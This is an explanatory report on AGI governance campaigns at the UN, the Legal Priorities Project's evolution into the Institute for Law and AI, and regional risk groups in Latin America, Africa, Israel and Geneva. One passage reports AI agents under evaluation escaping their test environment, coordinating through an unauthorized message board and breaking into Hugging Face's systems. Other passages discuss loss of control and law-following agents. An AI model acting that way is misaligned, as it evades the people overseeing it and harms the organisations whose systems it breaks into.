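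For the third phase, five authors, including Glenn, wrote scenarios of how AGI governance might turn out by 2035, from failure to success. They had first drafts by July 2024 (The Millennium Project, 2024), and the project published the complete study on August 15, 2026 (The Millennium Project, 2026). Scenarios like these can help officials think through consequences, but they don't show how likely each outcome is. The project's study of AGI and social cohesion is another Real-Time Delphi. Di Berardo (2026) announced in *Deadline extended* that it will stay open until December 31, 2026, and that the results will go to national workshops organized by the Nodes.

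### A panel for former presidents

Because of this study, the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly (UNCPGA) asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The Council is made up of former presidents of the Assembly, who each served for about a year, and is not a UN organ. Its members can give advice and use their contacts, but they can't vote on resolutions or spend UN money.

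The Bratislava Declaration of April 2025, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025), indicates the Council's standing. A record fourteen former presidents attended the meeting, and they were still hoping that the Assembly would let the Council take part in its activities as an observer. Most of the declaration is about wars and the choice of the next Secretary-General. One paragraph is about AGI, and it welcomes the panel's interim report and asks for a final version.

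The futurist David Wood, one of the five scenario authors, compares the Council to Britain's House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025). The comparison overstates the Council's power, because the Lords can amend and delay laws. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* exaggerated further by attributing the warning to the United Nations itself.

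The panel had more authority in science than in diplomacy. Besides Glenn, its members were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the world's leading AI researchers; Lan Xue of China; the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; Renan Araujo of Brazil; Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea; José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica; and Mariana Todorova, who chairs the Millennium Project's Bulgarian Node. All served in a personal capacity, so Lan Xue's name on the report doesn't commit China to anything. Glenn assembled the group himself, so its agreement with his earlier proposals is less surprising.

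Glenn's panel published its report on May 28, 2025. UNCPGA (2025) defines AGI in the usual way, as AI that at least matches people on most cognitive tasks. The announcement, The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), puts AGI's possible arrival "within this decade". The Korean translation, UNCPGA's *인공 일반 지능(AGI)으로의 전환 거버넌스* (2025), puts it within this century, which fits poorly with the word "urgent" in the title.

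The definition has since caused a more serious difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a briefing to the Council in May 2026, acknowledges that some people think AGI already exists by this standard. Glenn now divides AGI into three stages. "Early" AGI fits the panel's definition. "Mid" AGI, perhaps two to five years away, could rewrite its own code and keep improving itself. "Later" AGI would be turning into a superintelligence beyond human control. A treaty would have to specify which stages it covered, because a licensing rule for every early AGI might apply to products that millions of people already use.

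### The five recommendations

The panel's main recommendation was a special session of the General Assembly, where governments would discuss the other four.

A global AGI observatory would track research and give governments early warning of danger. Glenn (2026) proposes that it draw on the UN's new scientific panel and on UNESCO's assessments of how ready countries are for AI. This is the easiest proposal to carry out because no country would have to give up power. The observatory's value would depend on how much AI companies would share, and they have the most reason to keep the most useful information secret.

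An international certification system would identify good practice and then certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. Inspectors would have to verify that an AGI's values matched human ones and that it was neither deceptive nor out of control. Nobody has a reliable test for this, and Barten's Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the same problem. One Delphi participant doubted that anyone could prove an AGI was aligned, since people can't even prove this about each other.

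A UN framework convention would set common goals and leave the details to flexible protocols. It would sort AGI into levels of risk, with standards and licenses for some systems and joint international research facilities for the more dangerous ones. It would also contain red lines or "tripwires". Glenn's May 2026 briefing includes an example from the head of Microsoft AI, who would shut a system down if it could, without human involvement, improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously.

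The last proposal is only for a study of whether a UN AGI agency would be feasible. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Glenn accepts that AGI would be harder to manage than uranium because it could rewrite its own code and be smarter than its inspectors. Fewer than half of his Delphi participants expected a UN agency to be effective, so it was reasonable to recommend only a study.

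### Looking for a country to ask

The president of the General Assembly can't call a special session alone. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls one at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states. A single country can start the process by making a request, which the Secretary-General then puts to the others. So Glenn needs one government to make the request, and 97 in all to support it.

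Glenn's campaign has consisted mostly of letters. The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), with 230 signatures, asked the Assembly's president for a session in September 2024. In March 2026 the Club of Rome, best known for its 1972 report on the limits to growth, published a similar appeal, which it announced in *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). This appeal, *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, is also addressed to the Secretary-General, his technology envoy and the leaders of the UN's scientific panel. Its 43 signatories include Glenn, and most come from sustainability or futures studies.

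The campaign's busiest week was in September 2025, a month after Glenn's book came out. Glenn addressed the Council of Presidents in New York, which adopted another declaration that mentions AGI. He and Todorova then joined the Council for dinner with the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock. Glenn (2025) reported in *Mini Trip Report* that arrangements for briefing UN members were under way. According to The Millennium Project (2025), the week's meetings were also "paving the way" for an informal group of countries to lead on AGI, though neither report names a country.

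Eight months later, Glenn still listed a request from member states for a special session among the things for the Council to discuss. Slovakia seems to have come closest of any state to supporting the campaign publicly. It hosted the Bratislava meeting and asked the UN to circulate the declaration as an Assembly document. That put a favorable paragraph about the interim report in front of every government, but it was not a request for a session.

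The same list included some ways around the problem. A "committee of the willing" could study the idea of an agency without waiting for the whole Assembly. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which brings together national parliaments, could draft a model licensing law for countries to copy. Villalobos is leading work on a draft treaty at the Future of Life Institute. These probably have better prospects than the special session because a few interested governments or parliaments could take them up.

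### What the UN did without a special session

The UN was already working on AI before Glenn's panel existed. ThePrint reported that in July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres backed calls for a new UN body modeled on the IAEA, the civil aviation agency or the climate science panel. Governments chose something close to the climate panel. The Pact for the Future and its Global Digital Compact provided the mandate in September 2024, and on August 26, 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN said their purpose was to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides. Glenn's panel reported eight months after the mandate, so his report can't have caused it.

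The scientific panel has 40 members, and Bengio is one of its two chairs. He told Glenn that it has no working group on AGI, although the campaign had asked for one. In Glenn's May 2026 briefing, Bengio explained that most members worried more about present harms, inequality, human rights and the concentration of power, and that some resisted anything they considered hypothetical. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that could follow.

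The preliminary report came out on July 1, 2026. It covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). At its release, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would never cause catastrophic harm on its own. The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that Guterres called for a child safety pledge, human control of important decisions, wider access for poor countries and renewable power for data centers. Baerbock, who had heard the case about AGI over dinner, spoke about sexual deepfakes. A second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

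The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI then quickly changed its emphasis. Its first thematic brief, published on September 21, was entirely about loss of control, which it defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel chose this focus because AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating that summer had escaped their test environment, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more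 capable agents.

Two days later, at France's initiative, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

It is hard to credit much of this to the Millennium Project. The hacking gave diplomats a concrete case, and others had been campaigning too. More than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, had called for international "red lines" on AI at the previous year's Assembly, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Bengio is a link between Glenn's panel and the UN's, but he had his own views on loss of control and his own access to governments.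 Glenn's many meetings may have made some diplomats more familiar with the term AGI, but that is impossible to measure.

### Could a UN agency work?

The most basic objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. One Delphi participant noted that the world has struggled to police land mines, drugs, and chemical and biological weapons, which inspectors can physically examine. Software is easier to hide and copy. Another participant feared that compulsory registration would lead developers to work in secret, and suggested giving those who accept monitoring early access to the best chips. That might attract companies that want to look responsible, but a military laboratory would probably have its own supply of chips.

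In Glenn's summary of the Delphi study, part of the answer is to leave enforcement to national governments. Each country would license and audit its own AGI, and the UN would certify the licensing procedures. One participant compared this to aviation, where countries inspect their own aircraft under common international rules. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because an airline that ignores the rules can lose the right to land abroad, while an AI company can reach foreign customers over the internet or use its system at home.

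The campaign itself emphasizes the problem of speed. The Club of Rome's signatories complained in March 2026 that the scientific panel would need a full year to produce its first results, by which time AI would have gone through several generations. The panel published a preliminary report less than four months later, sooner than they had predicted. Still, that report came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact mandated the panel, which has no power over anyone. A treaty and an agency would take longer. Glenn replies that the difficulty is a reason to start immediately. He wants national licensing and a UN agency in place before anyone releases AGI on the internet, though by his own account of early AGI, that may already have happened.

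The hardest objection to an agency is that it would need the consent of the countries with the most advanced AI. At the Security Council meeting in September 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". China has been more welcoming. Its vice foreign minister told the Council a year earlier that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). But an agency without the United States could not inspect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It would also have trouble paying its staff. Jamaica Gleaner's *Growing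 AI fears add to UN’s heavy agenda* (2026) reports that American arrears of billions of dollars have already weakened the UN's finances.

Glenn replies, in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), that many people during the Cold War thought a nuclear world war was inevitable, and shared fear still led to agreements. He is right that fear can lead rivals who distrust each other to agree, but the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the main limits on their own arsenals directly and checked them largely by satellite. The Cold War is therefore a better argument for talks between Washington and Beijing than for a session of 193 countries.

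Events in September 2026 fit that reading. China's president skipped the General Assembly but met Donald Trump in Washington the same week, and the two countries made a narrow deal outside the UN on AI incidents. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) summarizes an interview recorded that July, in which Glenn had already discussed quiet moves toward a "G2" agreement between the two powers and progress toward one that the UN would broker. A bilateral agreement could slow the race he fears without a special session, but it would give the other 191 members no say in the rules.

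## Why did the Legal Priorities Project become an institute for AI law?

Unlike the Millennium Project, the Legal Priorities Project gave up its other subjects for AI, and it did so within about four years. Its original cause, the legal protection of future generations, had become harder to promote. Its leaders had also come to expect powerful AI much sooner, and lawmakers had begun to take the subject seriously.

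### Choosing what to study

The founders thought legal scholars gave too little thought to which questions deserved their time. In the 2021 podcast interview *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, from Hear This Idea, Winter described the project as a branch of global priorities research, which studies how to do the most good with limited resources. He wanted to start from the biggest problems in the world and ask what law could do about them, rather than look for the biggest problems within law.

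When the Legal Priorities Project launched in August 2020, it chose to focus on AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of political institutions. When a reader suggested nuclear security, the team replied that it was considering the idea but that the subject might be less neglected than the others.

The research agenda, *Legal Priorities Research* by Winter, Schuett and colleagues, followed in January 2021. It kept three of the four areas and left out climate change, which did not get a chapter until 2022. It also added research on how legal scholars should set priorities, and listed space governance and animal law as possible later subjects.

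The National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023) reprints the agenda's introduction and its chapters on AI and biology. The agenda's case for working on AI was that it could cause an existential catastrophe and that few lawyers had studied its long-term effects. It cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of such a catastrophe from AI within 100 years. Ord put the chance from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, about 330 times his figure for natural ones, and cheaper tools were making dangerous biology possible for smaller groups. The case for working on institutions was that existing political systems don't represent future people.

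The Legal Priorities Project warned readers not to put much weight on these numbers. Still, AI was already the largest risk on its list, by a factor of three, two years before the project made AI its main subject.

Many of the AI chapter's questions were about government, such as whether the law could slow developers down until they met safety standards, and how it could stop a regime from using AI surveillance to suppress opposition forever. Another question, whether an AI system could take its values from the law itself, later grew into the institute's best-known idea.

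### What law professors said about future people

The project's main early study was a survey of legal academics by Martínez and Winter. According to Harris's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, 516 people from leading universities in the English-speaking and common-law world took part. Nearly 89% were professors, and 80% were at least somewhat liberal.

In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, Martinez and Winter (2022) asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and then how much it should. They report that the gap was widest for people living in the far future. Participants wanted the law to protect these people roughly three times as much as it does, which would give them about the protection that living people have now.

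The survey also asked who has a reasonable legal basis for standing, the right to bring a case to court. The table gives the results from the Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations*.

| Who would be suing | Academics who saw a reasonable legal basis |
|---|---|
| People inside the jurisdiction | 99% |
| People outside the jurisdiction | 90% |
| The environment | 74% |
| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% |
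| Nonhuman animals | 59% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% |

The last figure is surprising because, as Harris notes, no court had ever let future generations sue. But "a reasonable legal basis" is easy to show, since a good lawyer can argue reasonably for a position that every court has rejected.

Almost three-quarters of the academics agreed that the law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the world at least 100 years from now, and 41% agreed for 1,000 years. Yet 55% thought environmental law could help people that far in the future, which is hard to reconcile with the 41%, because environmental law is only one part of the law. Winter called a similar result one of the survey's funniest and suspected the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a specific claim to be likelier than the general one that contains it. The inconsistency suggests that some of the experts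 gave quick impressions.

Martinez and Winter also surveyed more than 1,000 American adults, with similar results, and concluded that protecting the far future was "a democratic mandate". That conclusion is much too strong, because the questions didn't measure what people would give up for that protection. Participants could give every group a high score, and they wanted more protection for nearly everyone. The academics also thought the law should protect living people more than future ones.

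The survey also gave the project a reason for caution about AI. Only 56% of the academics were confident that the law could help with AI, the lowest share for any risk in the survey, compared with 84% for climate change. Winter's explanation was that people know far more about how to limit climate change than about how to make AI safe. That could also be a reason for a small group of lawyers to choose AI, because they would have more to discover.

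### How law could protect people who don't exist yet

In 2021, Winter leaned toward using the courts to protect future people, who can't vote. He argued that courts in democracies exist partly to protect those whom elections leave out. Constitutions could help, and 81 of them mentioned future generations at the time. But Nigeria and South Sudan had never created the funds for future generations that their constitutions promised, and the average constitution lasts only about 16 years.

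Lawsuits have since become more common. *Future Generations Litigation and Transformative Changes in Environmental Governance* describes a sharp rise over five years in cases that invoke future generations, and in judgments that favor them. Environmental cases have an advantage over a case about a future AI catastrophe, because environmental damage has already begun and judges can see evidence of it.

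Winter suggested using the law of endangerment to address that problem. Someone who burns down a house may get a harsher sentence if a person was inside, even if that person escaped unharmed. Some legal systems also punish the arsonist when the house was empty, because someone could have been inside. By the same logic, developing a very powerful AI without proper precautions might already be a crime in some countries. But a prosecutor in an AI case would have to prove a danger that experts dispute, whereas every judge knows that fire kills people.

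A second line of work concerned the duties of states. José Jaime Villalobos, Matthijs Maas and Winter argued that international law already obliges governments to reduce existential risk. The project also did research for the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, a document that collects existing obligations, such as early warning and reducing nuclear and biological risks. The Legal Priorities Project named the principles as the most notable policy effort its research had informed, but experts wrote them, so they don't bind any government.

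The third was about how regulators should weigh disasters whose odds nobody knows. American agencies compare the costs and benefits of major rules, and they discount benefits that arrive later. At 3% a year, a rate they have often used, saving a life 100 years from now counts for about 5% as much as saving one today. In 2022 the project held a writing competition on how to improve these calculations, with prizes of up to $30,000. It later admitted that bad timing might have limited the competition's effect.

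The project itself proposed the "Most Important Case Hypothesis", which holds that most of a law's impact may come from how it works in a few extreme situations. For example, a rule might save companies $1 billion a year but raise the yearly chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per life, roughly what American agencies assume, the harm comes to $80 billion a year, 80 times the savings. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction. The project hoped forecasters could estimate such effects and acknowledged that the approach might fail.

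A reader of Martinez and Winter's essay had the more basic objection that law mostly judges things that have already happened. He wrote that anyone who can apply legal standards to the future is "not a jurist but a clairvoyant," and that a legislator who can't define a violation of "securing the future" can only issue a mission statement.

### The turn to AI

LawAI now gives two short reasons for the change, the importance of AI and a gap in legal research on it.

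In May 2023, the Legal Priorities Project gave three reasons for its change of focus. Recent breakthroughs had led it to expect AI to transform society much sooner than it had thought when it wrote its agenda. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made legal scholars and officials more willing to take AI seriously. Researchers were also starting to agree on useful measures, such as safety tests and controls on computing power, which gave lawyers something specific to work on.

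The other reasons were unrelated to AI. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to longtermist causes, had collapsed in November 2022, and academics and policymakers had become less receptive to openly longtermist work. The project also thought it had largely made its case for protecting future generations, and it expected less from further research. Saying it had largely made its case is too generous an assessment, because the project had published papers and advised on declarations but had not changed how any country treats future people.

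The project then decided not to start any more major studies of general protection for future generations and to do fewer surveys of law professors. It would write more reports for officials and fewer journal articles, and focus on American law because an American company was most likely to build the most powerful AI systems.

The project moved away from biological risk more gradually. A staff member, Laurens Prins, had interviewed and surveyed experts to find the best legal ways to reduce that risk, and the 2023 plans still included his report. But the fellowship the project advertised that year, as reposted by LatestLaws, was almost entirely about AI. Applicants could propose work on the other existential risks the project covered only "in exceptional cases".

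The Legal Priorities Project changed its name between late November 2023 and early February 2024. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* lists a November 28 post that still links to the project's old website and a February 7 post in which "LawAI" advertises its summer fellowship. The mission also changed, from reducing existential risk and helping future generations flourish to promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law". The institute now introduces itself without mentioning existential risk or longtermism. Leaving them out makes it easier to work with officials of any party, though they may not realize how much the risk of extinction influenced the institute's choice of subject.

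### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Winter set out the idea of law-following AI in the *Fordham Law Review*. They proposed AI agents that would refuse to break the law even if their owners ordered them to.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut the cost of disposing of chemical waste. An agent that simply obeys might hire a truck and dump the waste in a river at night because that is the cheapest method. A law-following agent would check each plan against the law, reject that one and look for the cheapest legal method. If the company insisted on the river, the agent would refuse. Ordinary liability law would punish the company afterward, if someone found out. LawAI sees the two approaches as complementary, and its American team works on liability.

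In July 2025, Winter argued to a committee of the European Parliament that AI agents should be designed to follow the law. He said that laws come from democratic decisions, whereas a company chooses its AI's values by itself. When a parliament changes a law, agents designed to follow the law can change with it. He also warned that agents not designed this way would follow orders blindly.

The last argument is the most important. Today, a leader who wants to break the law needs officials and soldiers to help, and some of them will refuse. AI agents could replace those officials and soldiers. Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting fellow at the institute, argues that AI could remove the human checks on an American president, and calls the result the "Unitary Artificial Executive". Agents that refused illegal orders would restore some of those checks.

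One difficulty is deciding which laws to include, which LawAI leaves open by referring to "some set of laws". An agent that tried to obey every rule in every country would constantly refuse ordinary requests, so a short list of serious crimes would be more practical. Even then, many cases would be unclear, because lawyers often disagree about what a law means until a court decides. The agent could stop only at clear violations and pass doubtful cases to a person, but the outcome of those cases would then depend heavily on who that person was.

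This especially matters for the government AI agents Winter warned about. If a president's own lawyers told the agents what the law meant, the agents would offer little protection against the president. Someone independent would have to interpret the law for them, and quickly enough for software that acts in seconds.

Bad laws are another problem. In a dictatorship, a law-following agent would help enforce censorship, and Winter's argument from democracy does not justify obedience there. The 2021 agenda had also described the risk of "technological-legal lock-in", in which AI judges make the law resistant to change. Winter answers that agents can update when the law does, which is reasonable as long as people can still change the law.

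Finally, developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, including one to obey the law. Law-following AI would therefore depend on progress in making AI reliable and could not replace that progress. Henry Thompson, an economist and former fellow, is more hopeful about controlling agents from outside. He used a simple model to argue that budgets and government penalties could make even an agent with alien goals behave normally. That is plausible for an agent that needs money and can't escape punishment, but much less plausible for one that could defeat the authorities.

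### Treaties that carry themselves out

In December 2025 the institute extended the idea to international law. Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed treaty-following AI, agents that would keep to the terms of a treaty. Two countries could agree that their military agents would never attack each other's nuclear command systems. Each country's agents would refuse an order to launch such an attack, so the treaty would partly enforce itself.

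This would address the Global Challenges Foundation founder's worry that governments break promises when it suits them. But a government could secretly run other agents without such limits. Its rival would need to inspect the software actually in use, which few militaries would allow. The idea seems more promising for trade or environmental treaties, where countries already accept some inspection and a single violation would not be fatal.

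### Measuring the computers instead of the intelligence

A law about dangerous AI has to specify which systems it covers. Jonas Schuett, one of the project's founders, argued in a paper reprinted by the National Academies that the term "AI" is too vague for this, and that lawmakers should instead define the techniques, uses or abilities that create the risk. "General intelligence" would also be too vague, so a law on AGI might refer to a system's ability to keep improving itself.

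Computing power is easier to define. LawAI says governments can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it. Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Lennart Heim and Winter have studied how the law could impose extra duties above certain thresholds of computing power.

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (its adjustable values) on 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just over 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A model with 150 billion parameters might be nearly as capable, but training it on the same number of tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below that level.

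Developers can also build more capable models with the same computation as their methods improve, so over time more dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. LawAI is looking for measures that are harder to get around. A threshold seems most useful for deciding which models to test, as in Barten's proposed treaty.

### Radical optionality

Lawmakers risk banning harmless things if they regulate AI early and losing control if they wait. In an essay in early 2026, LawAI introduced a way out of this dilemma that it calls "radical optionality". Governments would put off some decisions but act now to gain the information, staff and legal powers they might need to make them well.

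Examples include the institute's plan for bringing technical experts into the American government quickly during an AI-related security crisis, and protection for whistleblowers, since employees may be the first to know about a danger. These measures would be useful under many forecasts. They partly address the reader's objection that lawyers can't foresee the future, because a government can give a regulator the power to demand information without knowing what will go wrong.

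The main obstacle is the regulators' small budgets. Winter points out that Meta reportedly offered one researcher €190 million, while the American government's AI standards center runs on about $10 million a year. The European AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute also have annual budgets smaller than Meta's offer.

Keeping options open can also become an excuse for delay. Companies that want no regulation will readily agree that it is too early to decide, and a power doesn't protect anyone if governments are afraid to use it. The institute turned to AI because it expected transformative systems soon, which leaves little time to prepare. Its approach would be stronger if governments also agreed in advance on what would make them act, as the Existential Risk Observatory tries to arrange in its proposed treaty.

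### Advice in Brussels and Washington

The institute's clearest role in government was in Europe, where Winter gave the European AI Office legal advice on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The voluntary code, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Advising on the code is better evidence of influence than giving a briefing, because the office chose Winter to help while it was still writing the text. But there is no public record of which passages he changed, and many other people contributed.

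His colleagues are also writing a detailed commentary with the University of Cambridge on the Act's rules for general-purpose AI. Judges and regulators in Europe often consult such commentaries when no court has yet interpreted a new law, so this could be one of the institute's more lasting contributions.

In the United States, much of the institute's work in 2025 was about attempts to override state AI laws. The first was a moratorium on state AI regulation in that year's budget bill. The institute argued that the moratorium might violate the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions with little connection to the budget out of bills that need only a simple majority in the Senate. Its lawyers briefed congressional staff on this argument, the threat to states' broadband grants and the lawsuits states might face. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin was so large that the institute's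 advice probably didn't decide the outcome, though it may have helped some offices explain their vote.

President Trump then turned to an executive order. When a draft leaked in November, the institute questioned the legal grounds on which a planned federal task force would sue states and raised concerns about a plan to withhold grants. Trump signed an order anyway. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow, has proposed a compromise in which Congress would override a few narrow categories of state law at a time and pass real federal AI rules in exchange. This fits the institute's general approach, since a broad ban on state laws would rule out options before Congress had anything to replace those laws with.

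### More lawyers

The project had the equivalent of about six full-time staff in 2022, and LawAI had 28 people by the end of 2025. It spent $5.1 million that year and expects to grow by half in each of the next two years.

It also received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships in 2025, compared with 638 the year before. The 2025 figure includes a new winter program, but applications for the summer fellowship alone rose to 4,971, nearly eight times the 2024 total. These numbers reflect interest in working on AI law, but the careers of former participants are better evidence of what the fellowships achieve. Two of the institute's former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more and a former summer fellow had agreed to start there in 2026.

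## What do regional groups, from Latin America to New Zealand, contribute?

LawAI can advise Brussels and Washington partly because it has lawyers who know both. Most governments have no similar group to advise them, and most people who write about catastrophic risk work in the United States or Britain. A few small organizations elsewhere try to provide such advice. They know which ministries are about to revise their plans, can talk to officials in their own language, and sometimes study questions that researchers in Oxford would not think to ask.

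The best example of such a question is whether islands could serve as refuges, which researchers in New Zealand have studied. The Spanish-language Observatorio (ORCG) had the widest contacts with governments but ran out of money for most of what it wanted to do with them.

### ORCG's first two years

ORCG, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, started with enough money for three months. Its team consisted of four Colombians, two Mexicans and a Spanish intern. They included a geologist, a food engineer and a lawyer who had spent 11 years in public service working on trade, foreign relations and defense. Juan García of ALLFED, who later became ORCG's director, was one of its two board members.

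ORCG argued that every country has to prepare for global risks, because most of them could start anywhere and no country can protect all of humanity by itself. It added that several Spanish-speaking countries are well placed to help. This is true but would justify a group in almost any region. ORCG had better reasons for choosing particular subjects. Argentina and Uruguay could probably feed themselves through a nuclear winter, epidemic detection was a priority for Latin America according to an international index, and the EU had picked Spain as a testing ground for its AI rules.

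Spain was the cleverest choice because rules written in Europe can affect AI companies everywhere, and a Spanish-speaking group could take its ideas directly to the officials running Spain's "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial of the new rules. GreaterWrong's *Guillem Bas*, a dated list of posts, shows that ORCG published proposals for the sandbox in April 2023 and a report on managing AI risk in June. Spain then held the presidency of the EU Council for the second half of the year, when negotiators settled the AI Act. ORCG welcomed the December 9 agreement in its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*. The timing was excellent, but hundreds of other organizations were also sending in advice, and nobody has traced a clause of the Act to ORCG.

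In Argentina, ORCG got a chapter on extreme food catastrophes into the working manual of one of the disaster system's technical commissions. This is a more concrete result than a meeting, but much less than a national plan.

ORCG's work on disease drew the most on local knowledge. In August 2023 the group mapped the high-security biological laboratories in Latin America and recommended safety improvements. A month later it published proposals for detecting new diseases in Guatemala. It then surveyed professionals in nine countries about biosafety. According to ORCG, they mainly wanted training programs and stronger regulation, and their main difficulties were a lack of money, government support and continuing education. These findings are unsurprising but useful, because a foreign donor might easily have offered advanced genetic sequencing instead, which ORCG itself had been keen on when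 it started.

ORCG also reissued its main report on the region with a foreword by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico. ORCG's *2024* credits the new edition with a burst of media coverage. *El País* in Spain and *El Tiempo* in Colombia carried ORCG's views that year.

### What happened to ORCG

By the end of 2024, ORCG had money for AI and very little for anything else. Its *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind*, published that November, called the boom in AI safety funding "commendable" but warned that it could overshadow other dangers. It listed six projects on pandemics, food and risk management, with a price for each. They included a study with Mexico's social security institute of how hospitals had responded to COVID-19, and an exercise in which Argentine officials would act out a sudden loss of sunlight.

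On April 30, 2025, the group made an emergency appeal for at least $55,000 within a month. ORCG had cut the list to three projects:

- helping Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica apply an OECD framework for managing new critical risks ($60,000 to $250,000)
- persuading Brazil to include a loss of sunlight in its national risk plan ($50,000 to $85,000)
- a biosecurity workshop in Mexico ($38,000 to $78,000)

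The cheapest versions of all three add up to $148,000, so the $55,000 would have paid for one of them at most. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer* records a grant of $212,510 for a single ORCG website about AI risk. ORCG tried to justify the other work by linking it to AI, pointing out that rapid AI progress could weaken nuclear deterrence and speed up the design of biological weapons.

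ORCG survived as an AI organization. By November 2025, ALLFED was taking over its Latin American contacts. In May 2026, the EA Forum page *Guillem Bas* still listed Bas, the intern on the original team, as ORCG's AI policy lead.

LawAI had chosen to move to AI, whereas ORCG had argued publicly, only months earlier, that concentrating on one risk leaves people exposed to the others. ALLFED can use the food contacts but has no obvious use for one in a Mexican hospital laboratory. Such contacts take years to build and can be lost when officials change jobs, as ORCG had already found in Argentina.

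### Nairobi, Israel and Geneva

The ILINA Program, which started in Kenya in 2022, trains Africans to do research on AI safety and supports their work. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, has taught at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi. He is also a doctoral student at Cambridge and a research affiliate of LawAI, so ILINA has closer ties to the established centers than its location suggests.

ILINA's main contribution is the people it trains. In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, held an event on AI safety and the "global majority", meaning the countries outside the rich West where most people live. Brookings (2025) introduced Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA, as "representing Africa". That is an achievement for a program less than three years old, but it also suggests that there were few people to choose from, since one junior scholar was speaking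 for more than fifty countries and a master's student for Oceania.

ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, is an Israeli group founded by the policy researcher David Manheim in the early 2020s. It works on AI and biological risk. In 2022 it helped organize an AI safety conference in Israel that introduced local computer scientists to the subject. Its most distinctive aim is to increase Israel's cooperation with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Israel is one of a handful of countries that have never signed it. Foreign diplomats have asked Israel to join for decades without success, but an Israeli group that understands the government's security worries might find a form of cooperation that they missed, such as attending the treaty's meetings as an observer. ALTER is tiny even for this field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025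 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $82,000 for it, about a fifth of the Simon Institute's amount.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert founded in 2021, is regional only in that it focuses on the UN's offices in Geneva. The city hosts the UN's disaster-risk office, the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention and, in July 2026, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Diplomats there handle many subjects with small staffs, so a group that can explain technical issues informally is useful to them, especially to those from poorer countries.

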